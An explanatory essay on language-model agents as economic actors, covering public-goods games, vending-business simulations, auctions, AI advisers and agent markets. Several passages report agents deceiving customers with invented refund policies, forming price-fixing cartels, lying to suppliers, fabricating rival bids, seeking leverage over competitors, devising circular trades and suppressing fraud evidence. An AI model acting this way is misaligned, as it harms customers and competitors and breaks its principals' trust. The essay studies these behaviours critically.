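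Models that reason at length before answering may be less generous. Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado gave models 100 points each to keep or put into a pool that would be doubled and shared equally. In a group of four, each contribution gives every member 50 points, so the contributor loses 50 while the group gains 100. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time and the reasoning model o1 only 20%. This is what we would expect if working through the payoffs leads a model to the textbook answer of keeping the points.

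Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, found that reasoning doesn't always have this effect. They placed 225 copies of a model in a simulated city of nine districts, each with room for 50. A resident's satisfaction depends on how full the district is:

$$f(\rho) = \begin{cases} 2\rho & \text{if } \rho \le 0.5 \\ 1.5 - \rho & \text{if } \rho > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

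where $\rho$ is the share of places taken. Everyone does best with 25 residents in each district, but a slightly crowded district is better than a slightly empty one. Suppose a resident moves from a district of 20 people to one of 30. Her own satisfaction rises from 0.80 to 0.88. The 19 people she leaves lose 0.04 each and the 30 she joins lose 0.02 each, so the city as a whole loses 1.28.

OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini tended to make moves like this, though less often when residents could post messages on a shared board. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which also reason before answering, consistently put the city first, so the difference seems to come from how each company trained its models rather than from reasoning itself. The behaviour was also partly prompted. The instructions told residents to consider both their own satisfaction and the city's, so the experiment measured how a model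 weighs two aims it has been given.

All these games have a more basic weakness as tests of whether models want money. Unlike human participants, a model can't spend what it wins, and it has no further task for which the points would be useful. The instrumental convergence thesis predicts that agents will seek resources that help them reach their goals, so it gives no reason to expect a model to hoard useless points. Generosity in a one-minute game is therefore weak evidence about what a model would do during a long task in which money or access would help.

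### Telling a model to make a profit

In early trials, models told to make money were not very good at it. In June 2025, Anthropic's *Project Vend* described how Claude Sonnet 3.7 had run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It was told to generate profits and failed. Andon Labs, which tests models by having them run businesses, helped set up the shop. Its *Safety Report August 2025* found that none of the company's real vending agents had made a meaningful profit, partly because they regularly put pleasing customers first. In its shortest run of *Vending-Bench* (2025), a simulation of a vending business, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to restock with goods that had not arrived, looked for a support team that did not exist and announced that it was closing the business before the run ended.

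Later models were much better at making money, but some of their methods were worse. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs to test 20 commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek v3.2. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes their 2026 working paper. Each agent started with $500 and a few crisps and soft drinks, and had a simulated year to maximise the profits of a vending business. It had to find suppliers, negotiate wholesale prices, set its own prices and deal with complaints. It paid $2 a day to operate, plus a fee for every piece of text it processed. Agents worked alone in some runs, while in others four agents shared a market and could email one another.

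The instructions neither told the agents to break rules nor told them not to. Soltes and Jung found a broad pattern of misconduct. Agents refused refunds by describing defects as normal product variation, and invented company policies to avoid processing returns. In the shared market, some agreed to fix prices. Three formed a cartel that they named the Bay Street Triumvirate, which broke up when one member found another selling below the agreed price and called this a "declaration of war".

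Because agents were charged a fee for thinking, they went from weighing each refund request carefully to dismissing most of them, often without a review. Soltes compares this to the short-sighted shortcuts that people take under pressure. It also resembles Simon's satisficing, in which someone stops looking for the best answer because searching takes time and effort. But for an agent that seeks only to maximise its balance, ignoring complaints was a mistake only if it cost the business more in lost sales than it saved in refunds and fees.

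Soltes says that the misconduct was deliberate, and that the agents' written reasoning can read like evidence of a guilty mind. That reasoning is better evidence than an economist usually has about a person, but it may not describe what produced the behaviour. La Nación's *Economía del comportamiento* describes a 2025 study in which Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation as it added two numbers. The model combined a rough estimate with a separate calculation of the last digit, but when asked how it had done the sum, it gave the school method of carrying the one. An agent's reasoning before it acts may be more reliable than an explanation it gives afterwards, but it still isn't a direct record of what caused the action.

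### Cartels and cheating among newer models

A simulation with newer models shows why such cartels break up. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a contest between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, which were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. If customers wanted 90 bottles a day and always bought the cheapest, each model would sell 30 bottles and make $19.50 a day by keeping to the agreement. By charging a cent less, Sol would sell all 90 and make $57.60. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Sol did what economic man would do in a single round. Over a whole year, economic man might have kept the agreement, because the others could respond by cutting their prices too.

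Software can collude without language. Fortune (2025) reported a study in which trading programs, left to themselves in simulated financial markets, ended up fixing prices. Their collusion emerged from trading for profit. Language models can also propose a cartel by email, and their training data may include many accounts of how businesses form them.

Models differ a good deal in how far they will go to make money. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices in a contest with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also lied to a supplier about a cheaper rival, and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. It sought power over another agent as a means of making money, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. Opus 4.8 had largely given up such tactics, so newer models do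 not always behave better. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Opus 5 made up bids from suppliers and reached a record average balance of $11,182.

Agents don't seem to need to cheat to make money. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a test by researchers at Sakana AI and KPMG AZSA, six agents managed the firms in a simulated coffee trade over 90 days. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 made much more money than the others. Under pressure to meet performance targets, GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades, which Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to take part in. If one firm sells coffee to another for $1,000 and buys it back for the same price, both can report $1,000 more revenue although neither has earned anything.

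### An assigned goal

None of these experiments shows that a model wants money. The theory of economic man doesn't specify his goals, and in these experiments the researcher supplied the goal in an instruction. AIport reports that in one version of the vending test, the agent was told to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance. If an employee cheated customers after an order like that, it would show that he will obey the order, but not that he is greedy.

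What the experiments do reveal is what a model won't do for the goal. In the notation used earlier for values as constraints, the agent solves

$$\max_{x \in A}\ \text{profit}(x)$$

where $A$ is the set of actions it treats as permissible. The instruction supplies the profit and the model's training supplies $A$. Claude Sonnet 5.5's set excluded circular trades, and GPT-6 Astra's did not. A simulation may make $A$ look larger than it is, because a model that recognises a game may treat lying as part of it, as a poker player does. That explanation would be reassuring only if models could always tell a simulation from a real business.

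Other studies suggest this willingness extends beyond vending machines. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau and Fung (2026) found that most of 16 models would suppress evidence of fraud and harm to protect a company's profits, though some refused. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) found that models were far more likely than human agents to fully carry out the same instructions to cheat. Specific prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually did not end it.

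Delegation also changes how the people giving the instructions behave. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* summarises 13 studies by the same team, with more than 8,000 participants. People cheated more when they could delegate to a machine, especially when they only had to set a broad goal and didn't have to ask for dishonesty. An agent told to maximise profit can commit fraud that its manager never intended, and can do so without wanting the profit. Soltes suggests holding the manager responsible but points out that checking every decision would remove much of the saving from using an agent.

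### Preferences that depend on the prompt

Economists predict behaviour by holding preferences fixed and changing something else, usually a price. The proof of the compensated law of demand, for example, uses what a shopper turned down last week as evidence of what she will turn down this week. This method is hard to apply to a language model because the price is part of the prompt. An economist who changes the price has to assume that the model responds to the new number and not to the new wording. If utility has the form $u(x; w)$, where $w$ is the wording, choices made under one wording are evidence about choices under another only if $w$ makes little difference, and experiments show that it often makes a large one.

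People are sensitive to wording too, so the difference is partly one of degree. But a person's tastes stay much the same from shop to shop, whereas whoever writes an agent's instructions can change its tastes. Horton did this with one sentence, and Buchanan and Foster showed that further training can give a model whatever attitude to risk its owner wants. This is useful to owners, but for theorists it means that GPT's preferences may be no more definite than those an actor displays across different roles.

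An economist could rescue consistency by treating each wording as a separate option, but the theory would then rule nothing out.

Even when an auction's rules make truthful bidding the best strategy, a language model may not bid truthfully. Parkes thought such rules might suit machines better than people. Albayaydh and Zhao tested two models in an auction of this kind, 30 times each. One model bid its exact value every time, while the other usually bid close to its value but matched it only once. The item always went to the bidder who valued it most, so the errors did little harm in this test.

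Guo (2026) argues in *The Deterministic Horizon* that standard truthful auctions fail if an agent's valuation depends on the prompt. Suppose an agent values a painting at £80 after reading a plain description and at £120 after reading a flattering one. The auction rules give the agent no reason to lie about its value, but they don't determine which figure is its true value, and a seller who writes the description can choose between them.

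### An adviser that misreads the menu

A model with fixed preferences can also give bad advice because it misunderstands the options. Kops and Tsakas (2026) analyse this case mathematically in *Choice via AI*. A user offers an AI adviser a menu $S$. The adviser reads it as a possibly different menu $I(S)$ and recommends the option it ranks highest in $I(S)$. They require only that if every option in $S$ is also in $T$, then every option in $I(S)$ is also in $I(T)$.

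Here is their example with holidays in place of letters. The adviser prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, but it reads Cardiff as Bangkok, Bangkok as Amsterdam and Amsterdam as Cardiff:

| Menu | How the adviser reads it | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiff, Bangkok | Bangkok, Amsterdam | Bangkok |
| Cardiff, Amsterdam | Bangkok, Cardiff | Cardiff |
| Bangkok, Amsterdam | Amsterdam, Cardiff | Cardiff, which is not on the menu |
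| All three | All three | Cardiff |

The adviser maximises a single stable ranking throughout. Yet when a user also prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, it gives her the wrong answer on the first menu, and on the third it recommends a holiday that is not on the menu.

Kops and Tsakas prove that an observer can test for advisers of this kind. Suppose an adviser recommends Bangkok from a small menu and Cardiff from a larger one that contains all the same options. It must have considered Bangkok both times, so it prefers Cardiff. A stable ranking and some reading of the menus can explain all the recommendations if and only if such comparisons never form a cycle.

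Passing the test does not reveal the whole ranking. If an adviser reads Amsterdam as Cardiff and reads the other two correctly, it never considers Amsterdam, so its recommendations fit a ranking with Amsterdam at the top as well as one with it at the bottom. If the developer then corrects the misreading, the adviser may start recommending Amsterdam to everyone.

The user can recover the adviser's full ranking if the adviser's reading keeps different menus distinct, as it does in the table. The user offers each holiday alone to see what the adviser takes it for, then works out the ranking from its choices on larger menus. But knowing the adviser's preferences isn't enough to correct its reading. Its recommendations must also satisfy the ordinary revealed-preference condition: if it ever picks A from a menu that includes B, it never picks B from a menu that includes A.

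### Markets of AI agents

Economists have begun to model markets in which language-model agents buy and sell. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) is named after Ronald Coase, who explained that firms exist because using markets is costly. People have to find out prices, negotiate and write contracts, which agents could do cheaply. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to compare far more options than a person could, and to bargain for longer because their time costs little. They also expect agents to decide more rationally than people, so firms will earn less from customers' mistakes.

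They don't assume that an agent is greedy. They write that it gets no utility from money, although a programmer can make it pursue money for someone else. The experiments support this. They have in mind an instrumentally rational assistant whose ends come from its user. Economic man's lack of ends, usually an idealisation, accurately describes such an agent.

This picture is most convincing for simple comparisons. La Nación reports that American current accounts pay an average of about 0.1% interest, while some online banks pay 3.3% to 5%. Moving $10,000 from an account paying 0.1% to one paying 4% would earn an extra $390 a year, yet most people never switch. Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, has warned of a scenario, so far hypothetical, in which agents move everyone's deposits automatically and leave banks without the cheap money they lend out.

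The evidence on whether marketing tricks influence language-model agents is mixed. Shahidi and colleagues thought agents would resist nudges, which steer people by how a choice is presented, and advertising that contains no information. La Nación describes thousands of simulated purchases by four leading models, in which countdown clocks, coupons and claims of scarcity had no consistent effect. Higher star ratings made a model more likely to buy, and higher prices made it less likely. But *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) cites experiments in which models were more susceptible to nudges than people were. Both findings can be true if models ignore familiar sales tricks but follow suggestions about what to choose. If so, firms will presumably learn to write such suggestions. Shahidi and colleagues predict that sellers will redesign their pages to influence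 agents.

Agents have done worse at searching and bargaining. La Nación reports that between 80% and 100% of agents in a simulated marketplace built by Microsoft Research accepted the first proposal they received. Nearly all the models did worse with 100 search results than with three. In another study, a high opening price left every artificial buyer worse off, though models that reasoned first resisted it somewhat better. These agents were impatient even though patience takes them little effort. Soltes and Jung also found that even a small charge for thinking can make an agent careless.

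Shahidi and colleagues were more cautious about whether agents would understand and serve their users. They separate what a user can't put into words from what an agent misunderstands, and expect better models to reduce only the second problem. They also warn that an agent supplied by a shopping site may steer its user towards the site's own interests. The vending experiments suggest that a faithful buyer's agent may also have to deal with a seller's agent that is just as faithful to its own user and invents rival bids to raise the price.

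The assumption most at risk is one that economists rarely have to state, which is that different buyers make different mistakes. Becker's random shoppers produced an orderly demand curve because their errors cancelled out. If $n$ shoppers each make an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two errors have correlation $r$, the average error has standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{r + \frac{1 - r}{n}}$$

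If a million shoppers make independent errors, each typically about £10, their average is typically wrong by about a penny. If they all use the same model and their errors have a correlation of ¼, the average is typically wrong by about £5, and adding more shoppers barely reduces the error. Reusens and colleagues cite early evidence that agents concentrate their purchases on a few products and that an update to a model can shift market shares substantially.
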